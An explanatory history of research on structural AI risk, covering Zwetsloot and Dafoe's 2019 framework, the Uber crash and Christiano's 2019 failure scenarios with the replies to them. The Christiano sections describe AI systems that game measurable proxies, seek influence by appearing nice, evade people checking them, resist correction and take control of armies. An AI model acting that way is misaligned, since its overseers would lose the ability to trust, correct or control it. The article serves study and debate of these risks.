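# How research on structural AI risk developed, 2019 to 2026

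## What structural risk means, and how AI risk was discussed before 2019

Structural AI risk is the risk of harm from the incentives and institutions around artificial intelligence (AI). This risk would remain even if any one person behaved differently or engineers fixed any one system. Research under that name goes back to a 2019 article on AI policy. By 2026 it also covered the possibility that people slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state.

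The pattern is older than AI. In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) used the theory of the "two-income trap" as one example of competition that leaves everyone worse off. According to this theory, houses in good school districts are scarce, so one family sends a second parent out to work in order to bid more, and other families do the same to keep up. Each family ends up with about the house it would have had anyway, but with less time at home and less financial security. Nobody intends harm and nothing malfunctions, yet one family cannot fix the problem by giving up its second job, because it would lose the house and the other families would keep bidding.

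### The terms

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that most analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI to do harm, for instance by faking a video to disrupt an election. Accident risk is the risk that an AI system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Structural risk instead arises from incentives and interactions among many actors.

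A rough test is whether changing one actor's behaviour would greatly reduce the danger. It would if the forger stopped forging, and probably would if the car's engineer took more care, but it would make little difference in the housing case. The categories can overlap. If the engineer was careless because a competitor was about to launch first, the crash is an accident with a structural cause.

Social scientists call this the contrast between agency and structure. Agency is what a person or organisation chooses to do, and structure is the rules, incentives and rivals that surround the choice. A price war can be explained by agency, by identifying the shop that cut its prices first, or by structure, by showing why almost any shop in that position would have done so.

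Much of the research concerns harm on the largest scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, would be horrible, but Bostrom classed both as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. By the same reasoning, a catastrophe that left people alive but permanently unable to direct their own future might qualify as existential.

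Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people want. Some authors, including Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also apply the word to institutions, so an economy can be called badly aligned. Misalignment often involves a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone pursues in place of what people care about. Exam results are a proxy for learning, and a school under enough pressure over its results may teach little except the exam.

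In a unipolar scenario, one actor with powerful AI dominates the rest, while in a multipolar scenario, many actors with AI compete or trade and none dominates. A takeoff is the period when AI goes from roughly human abilities to far greater ones. Usage varies, but people tend to call it fast if it takes days or months and slow if it takes years or decades. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) puts these two distinctions in a grid, since the number of actors and the speed of takeoff can vary independently.

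### The picture of a sudden takeover

Before 2019, the best-known accounts of existential risk from AI involved a single system and a fast takeoff. Bostrom outlined such a scenario in 2002. People build the first superintelligence, a machine whose intellect far exceeds their own, and mistakenly give it a goal that leads it to destroy them. In his example, they ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. He also considered a small group that controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. If the machine becomes powerful enough to take over the world, the future may reflect only that group's values.

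The suddenness comes from a feedback loop, which Bostrom described for an "upload", a human mind copied into a computer. The same reasoning applies to AI. A mind that can improve its own workings gets better at improving them with each improvement. If this happens quickly enough, one mind reaches superhuman intelligence while everyone else's intelligence stays the same, and it may become correspondingly powerful.

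On this view, the decisive work is technical. Someone has to give the machine the right goals before switching it on, and the state of labour markets or parliaments matters much less. Competition was still relevant because it makes the technical work harder. In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2018) judged that the danger from misaligned superhuman systems is much greater if laboratories and countries are racing, because safety measures probably take time and resources.

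Some writers doubted that events would go this way. In an essay for MIT Technology Review, the economist Robin Hanson argued that machines may displace workers at a mild and fairly constant rate even while computing power grows exponentially. Robots could take over human jobs gradually, and cities, firms and professions might keep much of their present form throughout. His argument concerns only the pace of change, since robots still end up with practically all the jobs.

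Bostrom himself had given a more general reason for caution, which he called good-story bias. People get many of their ideas about the future from fiction, so they probably overrate scenarios that would make a good film and underrate dull ones. His example of a dull, neglected scenario was sudden human extinction, with no warning and no heroes, so his argument does not single out slow catastrophes. But a slow loss of influence through ordinary business decisions would also make a dull film, so people probably underrate it too.

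### Earlier accounts of slow and unintended harm

Bostrom's paper also contains an early description of a slow existential catastrophe. Alongside sudden extinctions, which he called "bangs", he listed "whimpers", in which a civilisation of greatly enhanced "posthumans" arises and then evolves, gradually but irrevocably, until the things we value have disappeared or almost disappeared. This happens through selection. In a race to colonise space, for example, colonisers that put all their resources into sending out more probes would come to outnumber those that put some into living well.

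Bostrom thought such a process deserved attention early, even if it was slow, because near-term choices might decide whether it starts and it could be impossible to stop afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues cite this passage as a forerunner of their own argument, but they start from present-day companies and governments, whereas Bostrom's whimper happens to a civilisation that is already posthuman.

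The sociologist Charles Perrow had taken a different approach to harm without a culprit in *Normal Accidents* (1984). His main case was the near disaster at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable, and in that sense normal, in technologies that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that the parts affect each other in ways nobody fully foresees. Perrow called processes tightly coupled if, once started, they must run to completion within a certain time, which leaves little chance to step in.

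*Perrow's `System Accidents'*, a discussion of the theory's use in aviation, gives Perrow's thesis that some accidents come from unfortunate interactions among parts and cannot be blamed on the failure of any one of them. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so another teacher can stand in for an absent one, and the dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. A dam is simpler but tightly coupled, so nobody can isolate the failure of one component before it brings down others. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow's conclusion that catastrophe is built into such systems remains disputable. His theory also concerns technical systems and the organisations that run them, so it does not explain why rivals would go on building something that all of them consider dangerous.

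That was the subject of Alexander's 2014 essay. He took the name Moloch from an Allen Ginsberg poem and used it for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. In one of his examples, the first rats to reach an island have plenty to eat and spend their leisure on art. Once the population reaches the limit of the food supply, rats that give up art to scrounge survive slightly more often. After some generations no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it dies out. Alexander generalized that when competitors can gain ground by sacrificing something they value, those who sacrifice it prosper and the others disappear. Everyone ends up in about the same position relative to their rivals as before, but worse off in absolute terms.

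Some of his traps don't work by elimination. He imagined a country where tradition requires every citizen to take eight hours of electric shocks a day and to kill anyone who refuses, objects or fails to enforce the rule. Every citizen would like to stop, but no one dares to do so first.

A long reply on the blog Nintil argued that the essay was too pessimistic because Alexander assumed completely selfish behaviour. According to the reply, making people 95 per cent selfish instead of 100 would be enough to let niceness win. This is more convincing for some of the traps than for others. A few scrupulous scientists can raise the standards of a field by praising careful work, sacrificing little themselves, whereas a few rats that keep making art will leave fewer descendants and won't change how the other rats behave.

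Dafoe discussed the role of competition more academically in a 2015 article on technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than society's choices shape technology. The usual objection is that people remain free to use an invention or leave it alone. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise Dafoe's reply, anyone may make uncompetitive choices locally and for a while, but economic and military competition constrains what happens to societies at large. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Dafoe cited the old saying that technology only opens a door, and added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Japan, for example, had limited its technology for centuries when American steam warships arrived in 1853 and forced it to open to trade.

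A second post by Alexander, *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), is the closest precursor to the later research. It begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers support families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and at the end of the supply chain a mother drives her child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with software, and each step increases profits. An automated investment fund buys the company, and other automated companies become its customers. The economy keeps growing by every usual measure, but less and less of it has anything to do with people.

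In the smallest version, one firm buys steel and sells mining robots, another buys mining robots and sells steel, and the two could trade with each other indefinitely. Alexander acknowledged a difficulty with this. Companies are created to sell to people, or to other companies that do, so it is not obvious who would pay for a loop that serves nobody. He suggested that one might arise by accident or through drift. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the human customer, and each layer is slightly off from what the next one wants, the last may be very far off. He also noted that companies pursue profit as a proxy for what people want from them. Profit is simple to measure, but people want companies to make it without doing damage, which is harder to measure.

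Consulting by RPM's *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016) raises a further objection. The loop needs iron ore, and if humans own the ore, robots cannot multiply without human approval. This is a good reply to the idea of an accidental runaway. It is weaker against a gradual process, because owners may approve each sale for the money, and because ownership protects people only as far as they can enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues note that in 2018 the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered the possibility that competition from AI might leave humans too weak to preserve property rights.

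Although Alexander had described a slow, multipolar scenario in detail, in 2016 he considered a sudden, unipolar one more likely. He thought superintelligence would "explode while still in the lab", before anyone had time to build an economy around it.

Two years later, in August 2018, the idea had a modest place in the research agenda Dafoe wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The agenda listed four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI: lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, misaligned superhuman systems, and "value erosion from competition", in which each actor repeatedly has to choose between what it ultimately values and what will keep it powerful and rich. Dafoe presented the last as the danger that remains if humanity escapes the other three, and gave it one sentence in the list. Six months later he and Remco Zwetsloot proposed a separate perspective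 for risks of this kind.

### Timeline of the cases

- February 2019: Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a structural perspective to the study of misuse and accidents.
- March 2019: Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a society that optimises what it can measure.
- March 2021: Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes harmful processes that no single actor controls.
- 2023: Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell classify AI risks to society as a whole.
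- 2024: The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposes that existential risk can accumulate from many smaller harms.
- January 2025: Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues publish "Gradual Disempowerment".
- 2025 to 2026: Researchers meet at workshops on society after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.
- 2025 to 2026: Google DeepMind and the authors of official reports decide what place to give structural and systemic risks.
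- 2025 to 2026: Researchers try to measure disempowerment.
- By autumn 2026: Journalists bring the subject to general readers.

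## The 2019 article that added structure to misuse and accidents

Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their article on 11 February 2019 on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. Governments had adopted nearly 20 national AI plans by then. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that dividing risks into misuse and accidents would make such plans too narrow, because it draws attention to the last step in the chain of causes behind a harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. Policymakers then write ethical guidelines for engineers, restrict obviously dangerous technology and punish culprits, but overlook earlier points in the chain where they could have done more.

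The test of changing one actor's behaviour comes from this article. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assumed that in many situations such a change would leave the risk basically the same. They compared these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. If hundreds of hikers cross a steep slope, stopping one of them does little to prevent an avalanche.

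This led them to ask how AI changes the incentives and circumstances in which people act, and how existing incentives and circumstances affect the way people build and use AI.

### How a technology can make war more likely

Their first example is Europe's railways, which helped to cause the First World War, according to a prominent interpretation. Armies needed trains to mobilise, and the timetables interlocked, so a government had to decide quickly and move everything or nothing. Governments that mostly wanted to defend themselves, and were unsure what their neighbours intended, had little room for half-measures. The trains ran as designed, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but the example only has to show that a technology can contribute to a war without any malfunction or misuse.

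AI might affect nuclear deterrence in a similar way. Deterrence depends on secure second-strike forces, weapons that would survive a surprise attack and let a country retaliate. If AI made it much easier to collect and combine sensor data, one country might be able to track another's submarines, missiles and command systems and destroy them first. In a crisis, the other country would feel pressure to escalate before it lost them, even if it had no wish to attack. Fear of being tracked could create this pressure even if the tracking didn't work. The resulting war might not involve AI, so someone who looked only at its immediate cause would not count it as an AI risk.

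Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario was, but it is their clearest example of structural risk. More careful engineering would not help, because the danger grows as the tracking gets better. One government could promise not to build such a system, but its rival would have little reason to believe it.

The article also described a related problem in computer security. States already feel pressure to break into each other's networks before a crisis starts, and that pressure would increase if AI helped attackers more than defenders. The article briefly mentioned three economic mechanisms that other researchers had already described: AI may favour big companies, make it more attractive to replace workers with machines, and make personal data easier to collect and sell.

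### The Uber crash

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated their second question with the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by a self-driving Uber test car in March 2018 while pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had deliberately switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but these career and market pressures would have remained.

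The account of the pressure matches a Business Insider investigation based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. The unit's leaders were planning a demonstration ride for the chief executive, and some staff earned bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. In November 2017, a member of the product team circulated a document allowing only one "bad experience" per ride in a big year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply on its own. They said this was for safety, because a sudden manoeuvre could endanger other drivers and the human operator would take over in a real emergency. One employee pointed out that the change might also make the ride smoother. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore stated as fact a motive that insiders had partly inferred.

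The technical side was also less simple than they suggested, and the commentators who blamed the vision system were partly right. Nine months after their article, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, adopted its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB found that the car's sensors first registered Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in case of a false alarm.

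Uber had also disabled the emergency brake that Volvo builds into the car. Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the car had no way to decide between conflicting braking commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the brake prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the investigators also listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors, and they criticised the company's decision to put one operator in each car instead of two. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) quoted the board's chairman calling the collision "the last link in a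 long chain of actions and decisions", a point very close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint.

The result of their test for this crash depends on whether the one agent is the operator or Uber. A different operator might have saved Herzberg. But the NTSB considered long distraction a typical effect of relying too much on automation, so replacing this operator would probably have done little to protect other pedestrians. Uber made broader changes. It put a second operator back in each car, monitored operators' attention in real time, changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's automatic braking on. Because Uber could do all this without waiting for its competitors, the crash is a weaker example of structural risk than the nuclear scenario, though it is still a good example of why an investigator should ask about incentives.

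Rivals matter more in the article's military example. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, knew that autonomous weapons could fail dangerously, but he thought the United States might adopt them if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". A regulator with enough money and competence can impose the same safety rule on every competitor within a country, but no authority can impose one on every country.

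### The recommendations and the Oxford group

One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two recommendations was for social scientists and historians to join the engineers, ethicists and biotechnology experts already working on AI policy. They wanted this because many social scientists and historians study how war, segregation or climate change can come about without anyone wanting it. Outside economics, few social scientists had paid attention to AI.

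They also wanted people to spend more time on collective norms and institutions. These would require a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring, and enough political power to punish violations. Their precedents were the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences until the United States withdrew in 2002. They argued for starting early, so that governments would not have to work out how to deliberate during a crisis, but did not propose a particular institution for AI.

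Dafoe and Zwetsloot both belonged to the Center for the Governance of AI, part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Dafoe directed the center, and Zwetsloot, a doctoral student in political science at Yale, was an affiliate. They thanked the institute and the AI company OpenAI for support.

Dafoe had been moving in this direction for some time. In May 2018, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) reported his view that extreme risks could emerge even if AI technology stopped improving and people only added more data, sensors and computing power. In his research agenda that August, Dafoe described the catastrophic risks from AI as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. He thought the right institutions might be nearly enough to deal with these risks, and that without such institutions perhaps only "a technical miracle"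 would be enough.

### Competition in Dafoe's later writing

In *AI governance: opportunity and theory of impact*, a September 2020 essay, Dafoe explained when the structural perspective matters most. Someone who expects a single superintelligent system to emerge soon should concentrate on the few groups that might build it, while someone who expects an ecology of AI systems, or a general-purpose technology comparable to electricity, has to study society much more broadly. His example was the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change. It is hard to find a person whose malice or negligence caused these effects, or a moment just before the harm when somebody could have intervened.

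One reader of the essay objected that competition often improves safety, since people pay more for safe cars and baby products. The reader thought competition would make AI too dangerous only because part of the danger falls on outsiders. Dafoe replied that by "safety" he meant the part of safety that does not help anyone win.

He then defined competitive pressure as the amount by which a little more investment raises one side's chance of winning while the rival's investment stays fixed. If *p*(*x*, *y*) is the chance of winning with investment *x* against a rival's investment *y*, the pressure is the slope ∂*p*/∂*x*. The slope is zero if the contest is a lottery, or if one side is so far ahead or behind that more investment makes no difference. It can be steep when two rivals are close, and then both move resources into winning and away from everything else. Since whatever raises one side's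 chance lowers the other's, they invest more in winning than would be best for them jointly. This can happen even if the danger each contestant creates falls only on itself, though danger to outsiders makes it worse. On this account, competition does the most damage in a close race, and a laboratory with a long lead can be more careful.

Dafoe's 2022 chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* includes value erosion, the last of the four catastrophic risks in the 2018 agenda, among its four groups of risks and explains it more fully. Dafoe started from the structural risk that competitors in a race will cut corners on safety, and extended it to anything of value, such as privacy, equality or sustainability, that a competitor must give up some advantage to protect. He wrote that in the long run humanity's future might drift towards whatever survives competition best, whether or not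 it is good. He also compared controlling AI with the older political problem of controlling corporations, armies and parties, and expected the two problems to become intertwined.

### Who is to blame

Zwetsloot and Dafoe considered misuse and accidents useful categories and wanted to add to them. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger asked people to stop dividing existential risks from AI into accidents and misuse. He expected developers to deploy AI recklessly because much of the harm would fall on others, as with climate change. In his view, calling the result an accident suggests that nobody could have predicted it, which excuses the people responsible. Calling it misuse suggests that someone intended the harm. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but he thought most people were selfish enough to accept some risk of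 it for a large personal benefit.

The law has terms for cases between misuse and accidents. A person acts with oblique intent if they know that a harmful side effect will follow, recklessly if they know that it might, and negligently if they should have known of the danger but did not. The Uber engineers' decision probably falls somewhere in this range.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the words struck him the opposite way. He said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still thought "structural" was often the more accurate description. He worried that people would otherwise conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives to be less careful.

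A structural explanation doesn't have to be an excuse, though Shah is right that it can sound like one. By regulation, the NTSB does not assign fault or legal liability, but it could still list an operator, a company and a state agency among the causes of Herzberg's death and leave guilt to the courts. Similarly, career pressure may explain an engineer's choice without justifying it.

Steven Byrnes, who also joined the discussion, wanted to keep a word for AI doing things its designers never wanted, because newcomers often assume that AI could kill everyone only if somebody intended it, and he had found this assumption hard to change. But he agreed that accident and misuse do not cover everything. For example, two countries might fight a war with advanced AI on both sides, and everyone might die in the crossfire. The AI systems would have done what their owners asked, and neither country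 would have to be malicious.

### A kind of risk or a way of looking at risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced structure as a perspective, but by the end of their article they were writing about "structural risks", as if these were a separate kind. Clarke and Whittlestone tried to clear this up in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), a post that Krueger later recommended as a primer. They held that "structural" is first of all a perspective that can be applied to any risk, including accidents and misuse. If so, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk is structural, and Krueger's claim that the large majority is structural wrongly assumes that such a proportion exists. A better question is how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures.

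Clarke and Whittlestone found two groups of risks that the perspective brings out, one for each of the article's two questions. The first consists of AI risks with structural causes. For example, researchers who need publications and prestige may release language models that other people misuse to spread misinformation. The second consists of risks that hardly seem to be about AI but that AI makes worse. For example, AI might speed up biotechnology, which someone might then use to do great damage. Both groups overlap with misuse and accidents, but each also contains cases without malice or incompetence, such as the nuclear scenario. They accepted that one could reserve the name "structural risk" for risks where structural causes are especially important, but warned that the category would have vague boundaries.

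One of the article's authors later became more sceptical. A reader had objected to the article's description of the Uber crash as partly an accident, since the engineers must have realised that their decision would make the car less safe. The author replied that the whole scheme now seemed mostly an unnecessary abstraction, because things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often all three. One could sort risks by which of these is mostly responsible, but it is unclear what "mostly" means.

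This is convincing for the Uber crash, where nobody can say how much of the cause was career pressure and how much was bad judgement. It is less convincing for the nuclear scenario, where the danger would remain even if everyone involved were competent and well-meaning. It is therefore most useful to read "structural" as a way of looking at any risk, which also reveals a smaller group of risks that "misuse" and "accident" cannot describe. Later classifications, including Kyle Kilian's and Google DeepMind's, made structural risk a category of its own. Clarke and Whittlestone also included in the smaller group some scenarios in which competent people gradually hand control to AI to avoid falling behind. Paul Christiano published one of these scenarios a month after the Lawfare article.

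## Christiano's 2019 scenario of a society that optimizes what it can measure

On 17 March 2019, Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at the AI company OpenAI, published *What failure looks like* on LessWrong, an online forum. He thought the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system takes its makers by surprise, was probably wrong. He described two other ways things could go badly if people used AI throughout the economy and government before it became dangerous. In Part I, people slowly lose the ability to steer society, which he called "going out with a whimper". In Part II, automated systems fail suddenly and people can't recover. He noted that none of these concerns was new.

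### Part I: the wrong goals, pursued well

Christiano began with goals that can be pursued by trial and error. To get Bob to vote for Alice, someone can try many arguments and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for whatever will sway him. The result comes soon and is easy to measure. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is much harder, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded, so the helper has to understand the question. It is also easier to raise people's reported satisfaction with life than to help them live well.

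Organisations already favour goals they can measure. Christiano expected machine learning to strengthen this tendency, because it can try far more strategies than people can. People now steer society partly by thinking and talking about the future they want. He expected this reasoning to grow weaker compared with methods refined by trial and error.

People would try to use these methods by giving AI systems proxies for what they care about. Companies, for example, would use profit to measure how well they served customers, but eventually the most profitable strategies would mostly be manipulation, theft, extortion and regulatory capture. Investors would own shares in these companies and try to use the money to change the world, while advisers manipulated them into believing they had succeeded. Legislators would pass laws that seemed to solve problems, and in time the easiest way to make laws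 seem effective would be to make the problems harder for voters to see. Police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures.

Some invented numbers show how this works for the police. Suppose a city has 100 crimes a year and victims report half of them. With the same effort, an automated system could either prevent ten crimes, which would cut reports to 45, or discourage complaints, which would leave crime at 100 but cut reports to 30. A system scored on keeping reports low will choose the second option, though almost any resident would prefer the first. A good policy can even look like a failure on this measure. If the police prevented ten crimes and also won enough trust that 70 per cent of victims came forward, reports would rise from 50 to 63.

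Donald Hobson, a commenter on the post, imagined a system that lengthens the crime report form, and he expected people to see through this quickly. The city could then ban long forms, or ask a sample of residents whether they had been victims of crime. Christiano agreed that such repairs would work for a while. But as the arrangement became more complicated, people would no longer understand it well enough to design repairs themselves. They would have to find repairs by trial and error too, which requires another score, such as how safe residents say they feel. A repair that hides crime from residents might do better on that score than one that prevents crime. Eventually, large reforms would also meet opposition from the many automated systems whose scores they would lower.

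Christiano doubted there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would get richer for a while, and the loss of control would at first look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A state that stopped using AI in this way would fall behind economically and militarily. In 2015, Dafoe had made the same argument about technology in general.

### Part II: systems that seek influence

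In Part II, the danger comes from systems that have acquired their own goals. Machine learning in effect tries a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence could score well, since good performance is a way to gain influence. One reader found this argument circular. Christiano replied with the example of a competent system that wants paperclips in the very long run. It could reason that doing well in training will help it get paperclips later, so it does well and training selects it.

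Christiano did not know how often systems would come to seek influence. Influence is useful for many different goals, and the developers' intended goal is a narrow target, so influence-seeking could be common. But developers improve systems gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to gain anything by pretending to. Overall, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

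Once AI systems seek influence, that behavior would be hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to the systems that seem nice, then seeming nice becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks influence. Catching such systems requires someone who can outthink them. If they are cleverer than people, only another AI system could do that, and it may seek influence too.

Early on, these systems would mostly make themselves useful. Now and then one might fail badly, as when an automated company disappears with the money. But eventually society would depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. Influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to cooperate, because they might gain more from a collapse. Christiano thought the collapse would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few failing systems would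 disturb the conditions that others depend on, and the failures would spread. He acknowledged that this would look much like the breakdown of any complex system. The main difference from Perrow's "normal accidents" is that powerful influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards, and people probably couldn't get rid of them.

A catastrophe might not even be necessary. Generals might one day give an order to an automated army and find that it ignores them.

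### Why Christiano treated both as alignment failures

Christiano considered the problems in both parts of his scenario the most important ones "if we fail to solve intent alignment". An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its operators want. In Part I, people can't get a system to pursue what they care about, so they give it a measurable goal instead. In Part II, training produces a system that pursues a goal its operators didn't intend and behaves well only while that helps it do so.

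Christiano's scenario has a technical cause, so a technical advance could prevent much of it. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear example, which is purely structural, the danger remains even if the tracking system does exactly what its owners want. Competition and weak institutions explain why people in Christiano's scenario would keep using the systems despite their flaws.

But intent alignment may not be enough in all of his own examples. If a company's managers want profit above all, an aligned system will help them make it, perhaps by lobbying against regulation. Christiano and Critch later disagreed about, among other things, whether such a problem would remain if AI systems were aligned.

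### Objections and replies

The first replies to Christiano's post came from people who also worked on AI risk. Tobias Baumann asked why AI should make the problem worse, since organisations already chase what is easy to measure and a truly general intelligence should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano conceded that nothing about AI in general requires the problem. His forecast was about machine learning, which mostly consists of trying things and doing more of what works. Part I is therefore stronger as a claim about systems trained on scores than as a claim about all advanced AI.

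The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made almost the opposite complaint, that Part I described what was already happening. Jan Kulveit, later the first author of "Gradual Disempowerment", was a little more hopeful. He suggested that human values might be a combination of easily measured goals and a complex model of the world, in which case good enough proxies could capture them.

Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, thought no single story could cover most of the danger. In one of his alternatives, propaganda written by AI makes everyone effectively insane. In another, groups of people settle different parts of the universe and use AI to build utopias that turn out to be terrible. Christiano replied that these were different problems, because they could happen even if people solved intent alignment. Dai was not convinced, since the propaganda looked to him like an extreme case of getting what you measure.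 He also worried that readers would remember one vivid story and forget the other risks.

The researcher Carl Shulman thought the post gave a misleading impression of how its two scenarios end. A Vox article had described the first scenario as human irrelevance and had taken "influence" in the second to mean skill at persuading people. Shulman pointed out that in both scenarios AI systems would end up controlling the armies, and people could not fight back. Christiano agreed that Vox had misunderstood the second scenario, where control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence.

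But he defended the focus of Part I. He thought developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for example by having people rate videos of an action's predicted results. When things went wrong, the videos would still look fine, and the problem would be in facts too complicated for people to understand. He feared that a story about killer robots would make alignment seem easier than it is, because readers would think developers only had to forbid killing.

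Shulman also got Christiano to concede that Part I was misleading about timing. Christiano expected very powerful AI to follow soon after the events of Part I, so the period could seem brief to an onlooker. He guessed that a robot takeover might come on the order of a year after people lost control. He therefore did not mean Part I to depict a decline over generations.

Shulman went further and doubted that the intermediate stage would last at all. If AI systems are fairly well aligned, people will use them to improve alignment and undo the manipulation. If people have already lost the power to do this, they will soon lose nearly everything else. This is a strong objection, but it assumes that people can tell whether an AI system's work on alignment is good, and the quality of that work may itself be hard to measure.

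Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to Part II, arguing that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so would have reason to police each other. He added that the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this does not make it likely. Dai answered that no elaborate coordination is needed, giving the example of the many Chinese commanders who became warlords in the same period. A year later Ngo reread the post, found its account of cascading failures too vague to distinguish a recoverable shock from an irrecoverable one, and lowered his confidence in the scenario. His criticism was fair, since Christiano never specified which systems would have to fail or how closely they would have to cooperate.

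### Could people get stuck?

Part I does not directly end in extinction, so it is an existential catastrophe only if people can't later correct it. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (September 2020), Sam Clarke, who co-wrote the clarification of structural risk two years later, described five mechanisms that could make the situation permanent. Companies and governments that refuse to use AI may lose out to those that use it. Powerful people who profit from AI may capture the regulators. It may be unclear whether anything is wrong, because every available statistic is improving. Society may come to depend on AI as it now depends on electricity, while people lose the skills to manage without it. Finally, the AI systems may resist being changed.

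Christiano's closest historical comparison was the colonisation of New Zealand. The Māori sold land to the British for guns and metal tools. Each tribe was better off trading, because tribes without guns were devastated in the Musket Wars, but the Māori as a whole lost land to which more settlers could come. Early contact was mostly peaceful and the trade made them richer, so the danger was hard to see. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars to keep their position.

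Clarke also compared Part I to the adoption of farming, which arguably made people's lives worse for thousands of years. Farming communities grew larger than their neighbours and could overpower them, and after some generations they had too many people and too few skills to return to hunting and gathering.

Rohin Shah, who had expected AI to help people reason better and so solve Part I by default, praised the New Zealand comparison. He thought dependence and resistance were the main reasons to expect the situation to last. Christiano later came to see resistance as the more important of the two. He described catastrophic versions of Part I as a kind of "misaligned power-seeking" and said this was the main way they would become permanent. The New Zealand case fits his view, since the Māori faced opponents with goals of their own. If he is right, bad proxies and competition may start the process,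 but it would take something closer to Part II to make it permanent.

It is even less clear how bad the result would be. Clarke listed possibilities ranging from slow extinction to a world much better than today's, in which people live well but use only part of what the universe offers. He thought Christiano had in mind a world better than the present one, where human values are only one force among many. That could still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because humanity would have permanently lost most of its potential.

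### What researchers thought in 2020

In August 2020, Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett also sent 135 prominent people in AI safety and governance a questionnaire asking how likely such scenarios were, and 75 (56 per cent) replied. They published a summary, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, in June 2021.

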